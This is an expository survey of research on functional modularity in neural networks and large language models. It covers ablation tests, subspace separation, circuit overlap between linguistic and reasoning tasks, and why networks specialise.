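A network wired like these two triangles may not have modules in the sense of functions that can be removed separately. Suppose that A, B and C recognise words, C passes the result to D, and the other triangle then chooses a reply. Every task needs both triangles, so removing either one makes the network fail at all of them. If the edge between C and D also carries as much traffic as the edges inside the triangles, the system isn't nearly decomposable in Simon's sense either, although Q is still 0.36.

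The reverse can happen when all six nodes are joined to one another, making 15 edges. Dividing the nodes into the same two groups now gives a Q of −0.10. But a signal might silence D, E and F during addition and A, B and C during spelling. Removing A, B and C would then abolish addition and leave spelling intact, even though the wiring has no clusters.

Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, found a milder mismatch in trained networks. They trained recurrent networks, whose units feed their activity back into the network at the next time step. One network had to hold two independent bits in memory, and another had to separate two mixed chaotic signals. Training also penalised mutual information between groups of units, which is how much one group's activity reveals about another's. The networks became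 clearly modular in the correlations between their units' activities but only moderately modular in their weights, and the correlations separated into modules earlier in training than the weights did.

Tomoda and colleagues suggest that functional specialisation probably drives the change in wiring. The order of the two changes can't establish that by itself, and the penalty was what initially pushed the groups apart. Still, in this experiment, a researcher who measured only the weights would have dated the separation later. Correlated activity also doesn't establish that a function is removable, because two groups can be uncorrelated and still both be necessary for every task.

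### Two functions in the same two neurons

Researchers who look for removable functions usually remove neurons, and can miss a perfect separation by doing so. Suppose that a network stores two independent facts, a for task A and b for task B, and that each is +1 or −1 equally often. It stores them in two neurons, turned by 45 degrees:

neuron 1 = (a − b)/√2
neuron 2 = (a + b)/√2

Later layers recover a as (neuron 1 + neuron 2)/√2 and b as (neuron 2 − neuron 1)/√2. When a and b are both +1, neuron 1 is at 0 and neuron 2 is at 1.41. Setting neuron 2 to zero makes both recovered values 0, so the network has to guess on both tasks. When a is +1 and b is −1, neuron 2 is already at 0, so removing it changes nothing. The two facts agree half the time, so removing neuron 2 lowers both scores from 100% to 75%. Removing neuron 1 has the same effect, because it is nonzero only when the facts differ.

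A researcher can also remove the combination that carries a. To do this, they compute a and b from the two neurons, set a to zero, and convert the result back to neuron values. When both facts are +1, the neurons change from 0 and 1.41 to −0.71 and 0.71. The later layers then recover 0 for a, but still +1 for b.

| Removed | Task A (%) | Task B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Neuron 1 | 75 | 75 |
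| Neuron 2 | 75 | 75 |
| Direction carrying a | 50 | 100 |
| Direction carrying b | 100 | 50 |

Each neuron is equally important for both tasks, yet the tasks have nothing in common except the neurons. They use these in different combinations.

In this example, the two directions are at right angles, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees lines them up with a and b. If a lay along (1, 0) and b along (0.8, 0.6), no rotation could line the axes up with both, because rotations preserve angles. A linear map that also stretches and slants the space could do it. A map's condition number measures how much it distorts the space, and equals the largest factor by which the map stretches any direction divided by the smallest. It is 1 for a rotation and 3 for the map needed here.

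### Three nested tests

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) turns these possibilities into a series of tests. Each test multiplies a layer's activations by a matrix and divides the result into one block for function A, one for function B, and one for everything else. In the strictest test, the matrix can only reorder the neurons, so each block is a set of whole neurons. The next test allows any rotation, and the loosest allows any invertible matrix with a bounded condition number. Each looser test also allows every matrix the stricter ones do, so functions that separate under a strict test should also separate under a looser one.

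The researchers have to find a suitable map by training it. For recurrent networks, which perform explicit tasks, they trained the map together with two simple linear readouts, to minimise:

loss = error on task A using block A alone + error on task B using block B alone + penalty

The penalty keeps the map within the permitted class. The objective rewards each block for being sufficient for its task. The researchers then test whether a block is necessary by ablating it. At every time step, they apply the map, set that block to zero, map the result back, and let the network continue.

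They score the outcome with a double-dissociation index:

index = smaller of the two intended losses − larger of the two side effects

A negative result counts as 0. In the two-neuron example, removing either neuron lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points on both tasks, so the index is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Removing the directions instead lowers accuracy by 50 points on the intended task and leaves the other unchanged, so the index is 0.50. The theoretical maximum is 1, but if a damaged network can still guess correctly half the time, even a perfect separation can't score above 0.50.

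### Networks trained on many tasks

In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks of the kind used in animal experiments. Networks with the softplus activation function, which never goes below zero and has no upper limit, usually developed clusters of units that served related tasks. Networks with tanh, an S-shaped function whose outputs stay between −1 and 1, mostly did not.

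Saha and colleagues trained 256-unit networks on 11 such tasks, and both kinds reached more than 95% accuracy on every task. The comparison with the earlier study is not exact, because the tanh networks that Yang and colleagues analysed had a more elaborate design. They used that design because none of their plain recurrent networks with tanh learned all 20 tasks.

The main comparison used two tasks that should have little in common. In one, called Anti, the network has to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In the other, DM1, it has to report the stronger of two stimuli. To measure each unit's preference, Saha and colleagues used a formula from the 2019 study:

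preference = (variance in task A − variance in task B) / (variance in task A + variance in task B)

The variance is how much the unit's activity changes between trials of a task. A unit with variances of 0.9 and 0.1 has a preference of 0.8. In the softplus network, 74% of units had a preference stronger than 0.5 in one direction or the other, compared with 30% in the tanh network. Ablation gave these indices:

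| How the blocks were chosen | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked by preference | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best reordering found by training | between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The softplus network has modules made of whole neurons. The tanh network has hardly any such modules, because removing the neurons selective for one task does too much damage to the other. But it does contain combinations of neurons that matter much more for one task than for the other. A researcher who examined only single neurons would have concluded that the two tasks relied on the same mechanisms.

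The softplus score drops slightly when the search moves from rotations to linear maps, even though the permitted linear maps include every rotation. This can happen because training optimises how well each block supports its task rather than the score, so allowing more maps doesn't guarantee a higher score. For the same reason, a score of zero shows only that the search found no separation, and one may still exist.

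### Ablation and retrieval

Saha and colleagues also say in their abstract that content and style dissociate "under subspace ablation" in vision models, as do grammar and meaning in language models. But their evidence for this comes from retrieval. The recurrent networks were the only ones in which they removed a block and measured what the network could still do.

The vision and language models had no pair of explicit tasks to train on, so the researchers used matched examples. Each picture had one partner showing the same scene in a different painting style and another showing a different scene in the same style. Training moved the picture closer to its first partner in the content block and closer to its second partner in the style block. For language, each sentence was matched with a paraphrase and with a sentence that had the same grammatical pattern but different words.

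The test looked up an example's nearest neighbours in each block. In one vision model, Swin Base, neighbours in the style block shared the example's style 16.1 times as often as neighbours in the content block did. Neighbours in the content block shared its content 5.3 times as often as those in the style block. When the map was a rotation, the ratios were 7.2 and 2.6, and when it only reordered neurons, they were close to 1. The ResNet family of vision models was an exception, with poor style retrieval under every kind of map.

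The language results followed a similar pattern. For GPT-2 XL, Saha and colleagues measured how much better each block was than the other at retrieving its own kind of partner, on a scale where 1 means the other block never succeeded. Reordering the neurons gave 0 for both grammar and meaning, while a linear map gave 0.95 for grammar and 0.79 for meaning. Paraphrases often share words with the original sentence, so the result for meaning may partly reflect shared vocabulary.

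Successful retrieval, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the model uses the information. Saha and colleagues found an example in their own recurrent networks. They trained ten networks on a task that Mante and colleagues introduced in 2013. Each network receives evidence about motion and colour, and a cue tells it which to report. A single direction predicted the strength of the motion well, with an R² of 0.77, but removing it changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. The researchers accept that the natural next step in vision models is to remove the content block and test whether object recognition gets worse while texture judgements stay intact.

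### Can the map create the separation?

A linear map on 256 units has 65,536 adjustable numbers, so a search this flexible might find two separate blocks in any network, even one whose functions are not separate.

Ablation offers some protection against distortion from stretching. After setting a block to zero, the researchers convert the activity back, which cancels any stretching within the blocks, so the map can't produce a selective loss simply by enlarging some directions. Retrieval lacks this protection because stretching changes which examples are nearest. In some of the vision experiments the condition number was around 10,000, so a "bounded" distortion was not always mild, although the separation also appeared with much smaller condition numbers.

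Saha and colleagues ran their ablations on 500 trials per task that the search had not used, which rules out blocks that only fit accidents of the training trials. A large enough search might still succeed on any two tasks. To rule that out, the researchers needed null comparisons, in which no separation should appear.

They made two of these comparisons on the motion and colour networks. The objection is most pressing there because neither reordering nor rotation had separated the two tasks at any block size from 2 to 50 dimensions, so the claim depends entirely on the most flexible map. For each of the ten networks, they tried 100 random maps with the same amounts of stretching as the trained one, and trained five new maps after shuffling the correct answers between trials.

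| Map | Average index |
|---|---|
| Trained on the correct answers | 0.261 |
| Trained on shuffled answers | 0.010 |
| Random, with the same stretching | 0.0009 |

None of the random or shuffled maps matched the trained map for its network. A score of 0.261 is high here because the index can only reach about 0.37. The intact networks got about 87% right, and guessing gets 50% right.

These comparisons show that flexibility alone doesn't produce the effect, but neither is very demanding. A random block probably contains little that either task needs, and with shuffled answers there is no real structure to find. A harder comparison uses correct answers and two tasks that share a computation, because the search could then split a computation that should stay whole. Saha and colleagues compared DM1 with a version in which a delay separates the two stimuli, and with a version in which the network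 also has to ignore a second source of stimuli. The best linear maps they tried scored no more than 0.052 in the softplus network and 0.002 in the tanh network. The scores of 0.70 and 0.47 for the unrelated tasks were also the best of many settings, so they may be somewhat inflated, but the comparison is fair because every pair was scored this way.

Selection could also have raised the scores in another way. During training, the researchers saved the map every 100 rounds and kept the version that did best on a rough substitute for the index, so the choice favored the result they hoped for. Because they measured the final index by ablating the running network on new trials, this makes the exact scores less certain but is not a reason to dismiss the separation.

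The separation was also incomplete. Removing the motion block lowered accuracy on motion from 87% to 51% and on colour only to 84%. Removing the colour block lowered colour to 56% and motion only to 85%. But removing the remainder lowered both to about 72%, so the two tasks also shared something they depended on. These blocks are modules in the sense of removable functions. However, they share all their neurons, and the experiment did not test whether they are encapsulated.

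Such modules would be hard to discover in patients. Saha and colleagues point out that the classical inference from brain damage depends on neighbouring cells serving the same function, so that an injury in one place spares unrelated abilities. An injury can't remove one combination of brain cells' activity and leave another combination of the same cells' activity intact. If part of a brain were organised like the tanh network, strokes there would tend to impair both functions together, even if the functions were separate. Similarly, two abilities of a large language model can use overlapping neurons but separate subspaces.

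## Separate parts for separate abilities in large language models

Researchers who look for separate parts in a language model must first choose which abilities to compare, and many have taken their list from neuroscience. Brain scans show that a set of regions called the language network responds more strongly when people read sentences than when they read lists of made-up words. According to *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025), these regions respond equally to grammar and word meanings, but not to mathematics, music, computer code or reasoning about what other people think.

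In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2023) used this research to distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as its grammar and word forms. Functional competence is the ability to understand and use language in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people. Writing "the keys is" is a formal error, while calling Rome the capital of France is a functional one. They found the models of the time surprisingly good at formal tasks but unreliable at functional ones. They suggested that a model that used language as people do might need to develop mechanisms specialised for formal competence.

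Neuroscientists disagree about the claim behind the distinction between formal and functional language use. Hanna and colleagues cite Murphy and Woolnough, who object that the claim relies too heavily on brain scans, and Forkel and Hagoort, who doubt that the two can be separated at all. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) cites mixed evidence on whether language and arithmetic are separate in humans. Varley and colleagues (2005) described patients who had lost most of their grammar but could still do calculations with a nested structure. But Nakai and Okanoya (2018) found that processing the structure of a sentence affected how people processed an arithmetic expression, and vice versa, an effect known as priming.

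*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) adds that even if adults use different mechanisms for formal and functional competence, language and thought need not have developed separately. *Large Language Models* (2023) points out that the distinction can still be useful to someone who rejects its basis in the brain. Researchers can examine a language model itself to investigate whether it separates the two kinds of competence.

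### Units that respond to sentences

AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the neuroscientists' contrast to language models in *The LLM Language Network* (2025). They gave the models sentences and lists of non-words, and selected the units whose activity differed most significantly between the two. When they set these units to zero, the models became significantly worse at linguistic tasks, according to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025).

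Hanna and colleagues doubt that these units form a language network. They cite the usual problems with zero ablation and point out that a few neurons in any large model have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activity tends to pick out such neurons, and even storing their values less precisely can ruin a model. AlKhamissi and colleagues may therefore have damaged the model as a whole, as Ji and colleagues did when they removed 90 "keystone" neurons. This objection is weaker if AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the units with a significance test. Such a test compares the difference in activity with how much the activity varies, so a large activation isn't enough by itself for a neuron to be selected.

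A claim about a language network also requires evidence that other abilities survive when the network is removed. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) accept that the units were causally important for language, but report that AlKhamissi and colleagues got mixed results when they extended the approach to reasoning.

### Circuits for ten tasks

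Hanna and colleagues started from tasks instead of contrasts in activity. They chose five formal tasks, such as making verbs agree with their subjects and forming plurals of invented words. Their five functional tasks included naming a country's capital and remembering which object is in which box. For each task, they used 500 examples to look for a circuit in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters.

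The circuits consisted of edges, which are connections from one component of the model to a later one. Every example came with a "corrupted" partner that called for a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet" for "The keys on the cabinet". To test a circuit, the researchers ran the model on the original sentence but gave every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted one. They then computed:

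faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted score) / (full model's score − corrupted score)

Suppose the score is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs. If the full model scores 0.8, the corrupted run −0.6 and the circuit 0.6, the circuit recovers 1.2 of the 1.4 points between the corrupted run and the full model, so its faithfulness is 0.86. Hanna and colleagues kept the smallest set of top-ranked edges with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. The average circuit for verb agreement contained 0.7% of a model's edges, and the largest circuits contained about 3%.

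They compared the circuits in two ways. Overlap is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Cross-task faithfulness is how much of the model's performance on one task the circuit for another task can reproduce. The medians were:

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
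| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Judged by overlap, the models have no common part for formal competence, because two formal circuits share hardly more edges than a formal circuit and a functional one do. Only the circuits for closely related tasks overlapped much, such as naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to (0.43). Every circuit included every feed-forward layer, but leaving out the edges common to all circuits lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

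Cross-task faithfulness separated the tasks more clearly. When the researchers grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the five formal tasks formed their own group. This grouping was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of edges.

These results are compatible because overlap counts every edge equally. Two circuits of 1,000 edges that share 200 have an overlap of 200/1,800, or 0.11, whether the shared edges account for most of the circuits' performance or almost none. Hanna and colleagues consider cross-task faithfulness a valid measure of similarity for this reason. However, a typical formal circuit reproduced only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task. The formal tasks resemble one another more than they resemble the functional ones, but far too weakly to indicate a single language network.

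Two circuits may also differ just because their tasks use different words. Kisako and colleagues controlled for this with ten tasks in five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The circuits for arithmetic were similar whether the problem appeared in digits or in number words, but the models used a different circuit to spell out "2 * 1 + 3" than to calculate it. The arithmetic circuits had no causal overlap with the linguistic ones, even the one for finding the structure of a short sentence, a task that resembles deciding what to calculate first.

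Kisako and colleagues conclude that the ability a task requires determines which circuit the model uses. But the spelling task is a weaker control than it seems, because their main experiments scored only the first token of the answer. For "2 * 1 + 3" that token is "two", which the model can produce by translating the first digit and ignoring the rest.

### Forty-six tasks in larger models

Han and colleagues object to grouping all non-language abilities together as "functional", because neuroscientists distinguish several brain networks for reasoning as well as one for language. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, they compared four domains, each of which they associate with a different brain network: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning (20 tasks in arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). Many of the tasks have never been tested in a brain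 scanner, so assigning them to networks is partly a hypothesis.

To find the neurons that matter for a task, Han and colleagues used attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. Each problem comes as a minimal pair, two versions that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A neuron's score is:

attribution = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × slope

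The slope is how fast the model's preference for the right answer rises with the neuron's activation. For the invented neuron from the section on ablation, the attribution is (3.0 − 1.0) × 0.5 = 1.0. Patching reduced the margin by the same amount, because nothing later in that network responded to the neuron. In a real model the slope changes as the activation changes, so attribution is only an estimate. But a researcher can get it for every neuron from two ordinary runs and one calculation of gradients. Patching the neurons one at a time would take more than a million runs per problem in even the smallest of these models.

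For each task, Han and colleagues kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution, or between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per model. The overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks from the same domain and 3.0% between tasks from different domains. If each task has 2,000 neurons, these percentages correspond to about 457 and 117 shared neurons. Two random sets of that size from a pool of two million would share about two. The selected neurons therefore differ clearly between domains, but they still overlap far more than they would by chance.

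Han and colleagues then tested the neurons by ablation. While a model worked on one task, they took the top neurons for another task and gave them the activations they would have had on the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points if both tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points if they did not. The losses by domain were:

| Source of the altered neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain (points) | Loss on tasks in other domains (points) |
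|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The separation is strongest for language. For social reasoning, the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

The size of these losses depends heavily on the kind of ablation. Swapping in an activation from the alternative problem removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also tried replacing the activations with their mean or with zero. The losses within a domain were then only 1.5 to 8.5 points, though still at least twice as large as the losses on other domains' tasks. The top neurons are therefore specialised, but a model without them keeps most of the ability.

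Altering more neurons causes more harm, but the harm is less selective. When the researchers raised the share of neurons altered in the same model from 0.1% to 5%, again using activations from the alternative problems, the loss within a domain rose from 18.3 to 43.0 points and the loss in other domains rose from 2.0 to 16.6. To count as a module, a set of neurons would have to produce the large loss of the bigger ablation with the selectivity of the smaller one.

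This pattern may also reconcile the findings of Han and colleagues with those of Hanna and colleagues. When Han and colleagues took the top 5% of neurons, average overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. The earlier study by Hanna and colleagues found similar overlaps of 0.15 for two formal circuits and 0.11 for mixed pairs. Edges and neurons aren't directly comparable, so the match may be a coincidence. But both results would make sense if the units that matter most for a task were specialised and the many others it needs were shared.

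Tasks in the same domain use similar words, which could produce overlap without any shared reasoning. As one check, Han and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. The method separated language from everything else but did not separate the three reasoning domains from one another. Shared words alone are therefore not enough to produce the result in every model. However, GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, so there was little for attribution to find. A larger model might also separate the topics because it represents them more richly.

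A second check partly addresses this concern. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks automatically and compared the groups with the four domains, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78, while the best grouping by prompt meaning scored 0.39. However, seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt template, which may account for some of their overlap.

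### Languages, code and academic subjects

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, from the same month (August 2026). They studied two sets of domains in three models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, with a total of 939,008 feed-forward neurons. The first set was academic: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The second was English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

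They measured each neuron's average activity on text from each domain, ignoring its sign, and computed:

share for a domain = average activity in that domain / sum of the averages in all four domains

A neuron with average activations of 1.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 in four domains has a share of 60% for the first, while a neuron equally active in all four has a share of 25% for each. No neuron had a share above 60% for an academic subject, but between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons did for languages and code, depending on the model. Yet a probe could identify the subject of a question from the model's activity more than 85% of the time, so the models' activity contained information about the subject even though no neurons were reserved for it.

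Armstrong and colleagues then set the most selective 2% of neurons for each domain to zero, and subtracted the damage done by zeroing an equal number of random neurons. For languages and code, the loss on the matching kind of text rose by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 in the three models, while the loss on other kinds hardly changed. A rise of 1.82 means the probability of the right next token typically falls to about a sixth of what it was.

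Removing an academic subject's neurons lowered accuracy on that subject by 12 to 18 points on average and on other subjects by only 3 to 8, although Armstrong and colleagues call this pattern of damage flat. They also state that the damage to the matching subject was never more than 2.4 times the damage to the others, but their own figures contradict this. The model with the smallest damage to other subjects (3.1 points) lost at least 12.1 points on the matching ones, a ratio of at least 3.9. The damage was therefore somewhat selective for subjects too, though they are much less separate than the languages.

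The neurons selective for code turned out to matter for mathematics. The table gives scores on GSM8K, whose word problems are written in English.

| Neurons set to zero | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
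| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Masking the code neurons lowered the score by 16 to 24 points more than masking random ones. The test had only 150 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, and the Qwen model did better with random neurons masked. Each model was also tested with only one random set, and the control that Ji and colleagues ran shows how misleading a single set can be. But masking the code neurons had the largest effect in all three models, which would be unlikely by chance.

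Armstrong and colleagues conclude that these neurons carry mathematical reasoning, but the neurons may only respond to numbers, operators or equals signs. Of the four kinds of text, only code was full of these, so a neuron that responds to any of them would have looked selective for code. Han and colleagues, who selected neurons in a different way, also found that arithmetic and code tasks share many neurons.

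### Why the two studies seem to conflict

One reason is that the studies define a specialised neuron differently. A neuron might have an average activation of 1.0 on questions from every subject. Its share is then 25% for each subject, so Armstrong and colleagues would call it unselective. But on an addition problem, its activation might be 1.4 when the answer is 101 and 0.6 when the answer is 102. Multiplying that difference of 0.8 by a slope of 0.5 gives an attribution of 0.4. If its activation is 1.0 on both versions of a biology question, its attribution is zero, so Han and colleagues would count it as an arithmetic neuron.

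Attribution can miss neurons too. Suppose another neuron has an activation of 2.0 on all Chinese text and close to zero on everything else. Its share for Chinese is nearly 100%. But both versions of a Chinese minimal pair are in Chinese, so the activations cancel and the attribution is zero, even if the model can't write Chinese without this neuron. Average activity is better for finding neurons that help with a whole kind of text, and attribution for finding those that help to choose between answers. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based methods might find neurons that theirs misses.

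Han and colleagues also chose their domains by the type of reasoning a task requires, whereas academic subjects are divided by topic. Exam questions on anatomy and history may require the same operations, such as recalling a fact and comparing it with the options. The results of Han and colleagues do not imply that those two subjects should have separate neurons. One subject can also require several kinds of reasoning, and the quantitative group contained both physics and formal logic.

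Model size is a less convincing explanation, although the smallest model in Han and colleagues' main analysis has more than three times as many parameters as the largest in the other study. Armstrong and colleagues found that damage to languages and code grew with size, but they had only one model of each size, and each came from a different family. Among the six larger models, selectivity didn't rise steadily with size. The ratio of losses within domains to losses across them was 6.1 at 24 billion parameters, 12.3 in one of the 32-billion models and 8.5 at 123 billion. Hanna and colleagues found some separation in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, as did Kisako and colleagues.

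Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, studied a model with 2 billion parameters. Suppressing groups of features (directions in the model's activity) harmed the capabilities linked to them more than suppressing unrelated groups did. However, the researchers had used the effects of interventions to help decide which groups counted as linked, so this result is partly true by construction.

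### An experiment that would decide

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the method, the domains and the model size independently. They could take Mistral-7B from one study and Llama-3.1-70B from the other, and test both models on both sets of domains. This means rewriting the examination questions as minimal pairs, for example by changing one symptom in a medical question so that a different diagnosis becomes correct. They would then select the same number of neurons by average activity and by attribution, replace them with their mean activations, and measure the losses on tasks that had played no part in the selection. The explanations predict different results:

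| Main reason for the conflict | Where selective losses should appear |
|---|---|
| Method of selection | With attribution but not average activity, in both models and both sets of domains |
| Choice of domains | For types of reasoning but not academic subjects, in both models and with both methods |
| Model size | In the larger model only, with both methods and both sets of domains |

Several reasons may apply at once. If so, the selective losses would appear only in some combinations, such as attribution applied to types of reasoning. The evidence so far makes this more likely than an effect of size alone. The experiment would also need prompts with the same format in every domain, and many random sets of neurons that disturb the model as much as the selected ones do.

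### Arithmetic without logic

All these studies first sort tasks into domains and then look for the parts of the model that each domain depends on. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead began by sorting a model's weights without using any tasks. They then removed some of the weights and tested which abilities suffered.

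They sorted directions in the model's weight space by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. A passage that the model has memorised word for word typically depends on precise weight values, so its curvature is high in some direction. But that direction is different for each memorised passage, so when curvature is averaged over many texts, the directions used for memorising are flatter than those used for general skills. For example, if one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single passage and zero for 999 others, its average is 0.1, while a direction that serves a general skill and has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000 passages has an average of 1.

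Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature for the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 from about 20 million tokens. They then split the feed-forward weights into components, ranked these by curvature and deleted the flattest. As they had hoped, the model became much less likely to recite passages from its training text, but it also became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. It could still find a fact in a text it was given, and its logical reasoning held up and in some cases improved.

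Merullo and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and factual recall rely on narrow, specialised directions in the weights, even when the model hasn't memorised the particular sum. As evidence, they found that deleting components reduced performance most on the tasks whose data activated those components most strongly.

The result does not match the domains used by Han and colleagues, who grouped arithmetic and logic under formal reasoning and found that tasks in this domain share many neurons. Both findings can be true, because two abilities may share neurons and still depend on different directions, as the two tasks in Saha and colleagues' tanh network do.

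A difference in difficulty could also explain the finding. Arithmetic and factual recall have exact answers, so a small disturbance that turns 101 into 102 makes the answer wrong. Many logic problems have only a few possible answers and may tolerate more noise. An edit that harmed logic but spared arithmetic would rule out this explanation.

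## Why parts of a network specialise

The models that Han and colleagues studied came to use different neurons for grammar and arithmetic during training, without a designer assigning them. Researchers have proposed several causes for this division, and they can test a proposed cause by training small networks that differ only in that factor.

### Tasks that need different features

Features that help with one task may be useless for another. To recognise a particular person, a network has to register small differences between faces, but it can ignore these when it only has to tell a face from a chair. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) asked whether the need for different features could explain why the human brain processes faces separately from other objects. Networks trained only on faces or only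 on objects did poorly on the other task. Networks trained on both tasks split into separate systems for each, although nothing in the design required it. Other visual categories also separated, to varying degrees.

Gradient descent suggests how a split could begin. Suppose that, by chance, a unit starts with a weight of 0.9 to the outputs for faces and 0.1 to those for objects. The error at each output changes the unit's incoming weights in proportion to the unit's weight to that output. If the errors are equally large, those on faces therefore move the incoming weights nine times as far as those on objects. The unit becomes more useful for faces, which tends to strengthen its connection to the face outputs. If both tasks need the same feature, such as an edge detector, their errors push the incoming weights in the same direction and the unit can stay shared.

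Some preference for faces may not need training. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* discusses units that respond selectively to faces in networks with random weights. These units can't recognise anyone, but they could supply the unequal starting point. The experiment by Dobs and colleagues also doesn't settle how the brain came to process faces and objects separately. According to *A tale of two lexica*, which makes a similar argument about how the brain represents words, Dobs and colleagues considered an accident of evolution as one possible explanation. Their networks show that optimisation can produce this separation, so an accident isn't needed to explain it, though it remains possible.

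### Training data in separate blocks

A language model has only one task, predicting the next token, but its training text may come in blocks that have little in common, such as Chinese and Spanish. These blocks could produce separate neurons because the slope for a neuron's outgoing weight is the error multiplied by the neuron's activation. If a neuron is active on Chinese text but has an activation of zero on all Spanish text, the slope is zero on Spanish text, so only Chinese text changes its outgoing weights. Two academic subjects written in English share most of their words and grammar, so a neuron that is active on one will usually be active on the other, and text from both will change its weights.

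This would explain why Armstrong and colleagues found neurons reserved for languages and code but none for academic subjects. But so far it is an inference from models that had finished training, and languages differ from subjects in other ways too. A researcher could test it by giving every word in half of an English text collection a new token. Both halves would still have the same grammar and subject matter, so any separate neurons would have to come from the lack of shared tokens.

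### A cost on connections

Networks might also specialise because connections are expensive. To impose a cost, researchers add a penalty to the loss:

total loss = average loss on the tasks + l × average size of the weights

Here l sets the strength of the penalty. If "size" means a weight's absolute value, the penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, and a weight stays nonzero only if it reduces the task loss by enough to offset the penalty it adds. If "size" means the square of the weight, the pull weakens as the weight shrinks. At a weight of 0.01, the slope of the absolute value is 1 and the slope of the square is only 0.02, so many small weights remain.

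In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) applied these penalties to a network with three hidden layers of 300 units. The network had to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) all at once from two seven-digit binary numbers, a and b. After training, they switched off the weights one at a time and measured how much the output for each rule changed. They used these measurements to compute a score that is higher when the important weights matter mainly for a single rule.

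In the deepest block of hidden weights, the median score over 30 runs was 0.277 without a penalty, 0.481 with l at 1, and 0.883 with l at 5. With l at 5, the score was 0.516 after 1,000 passes through the training data and reached 0.883 only after 5,000. The first block stayed comparatively unspecialised, which makes sense if all five rules need similar information about a and b.

The squared penalty produced less specialisation in the deeper blocks than the absolute one, even with the same l. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the form of the penalty, but the same l doesn't penalise weights equally in both cases, because the square of a small weight is much smaller than its absolute value. A fairer comparison would adjust l until both penalties had the same effect on overall accuracy.

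Shi and colleagues also kept only the weights that mattered most for one rule and silenced the rest. These subnetworks retained much of their accuracy on that rule and did worse on the others, but the separation was moderate. When one rule counted five times as much as the others in training, the subnetworks' relative accuracy on their own rule exceeded their average on the other four by about 0.16 to 0.19 in the most selective conditions. The design also favoured specialisation near the output, because each rule had its own output units. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether similar subnetworks would form if nobody had defined the tasks in advance.

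In a brain, the resources a connection needs also depend on its length. Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues modelled this in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links* (2023) by giving each unit a position in three-dimensional space. Their networks developed dense local clusters with some connections between them, and units with similar functions ended up close together. But individual units responded to a mixture of task variables rather than just one.

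In *Paying the price for reach* (2025), a stronger wiring penalty made networks more modular, and a moderate penalty did so without harming performance. But penalising wiring may not be enough by itself to produce modules. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) point out that two studies of spatially embedded networks each needed a further constraint or optimisation technique before modules appeared.

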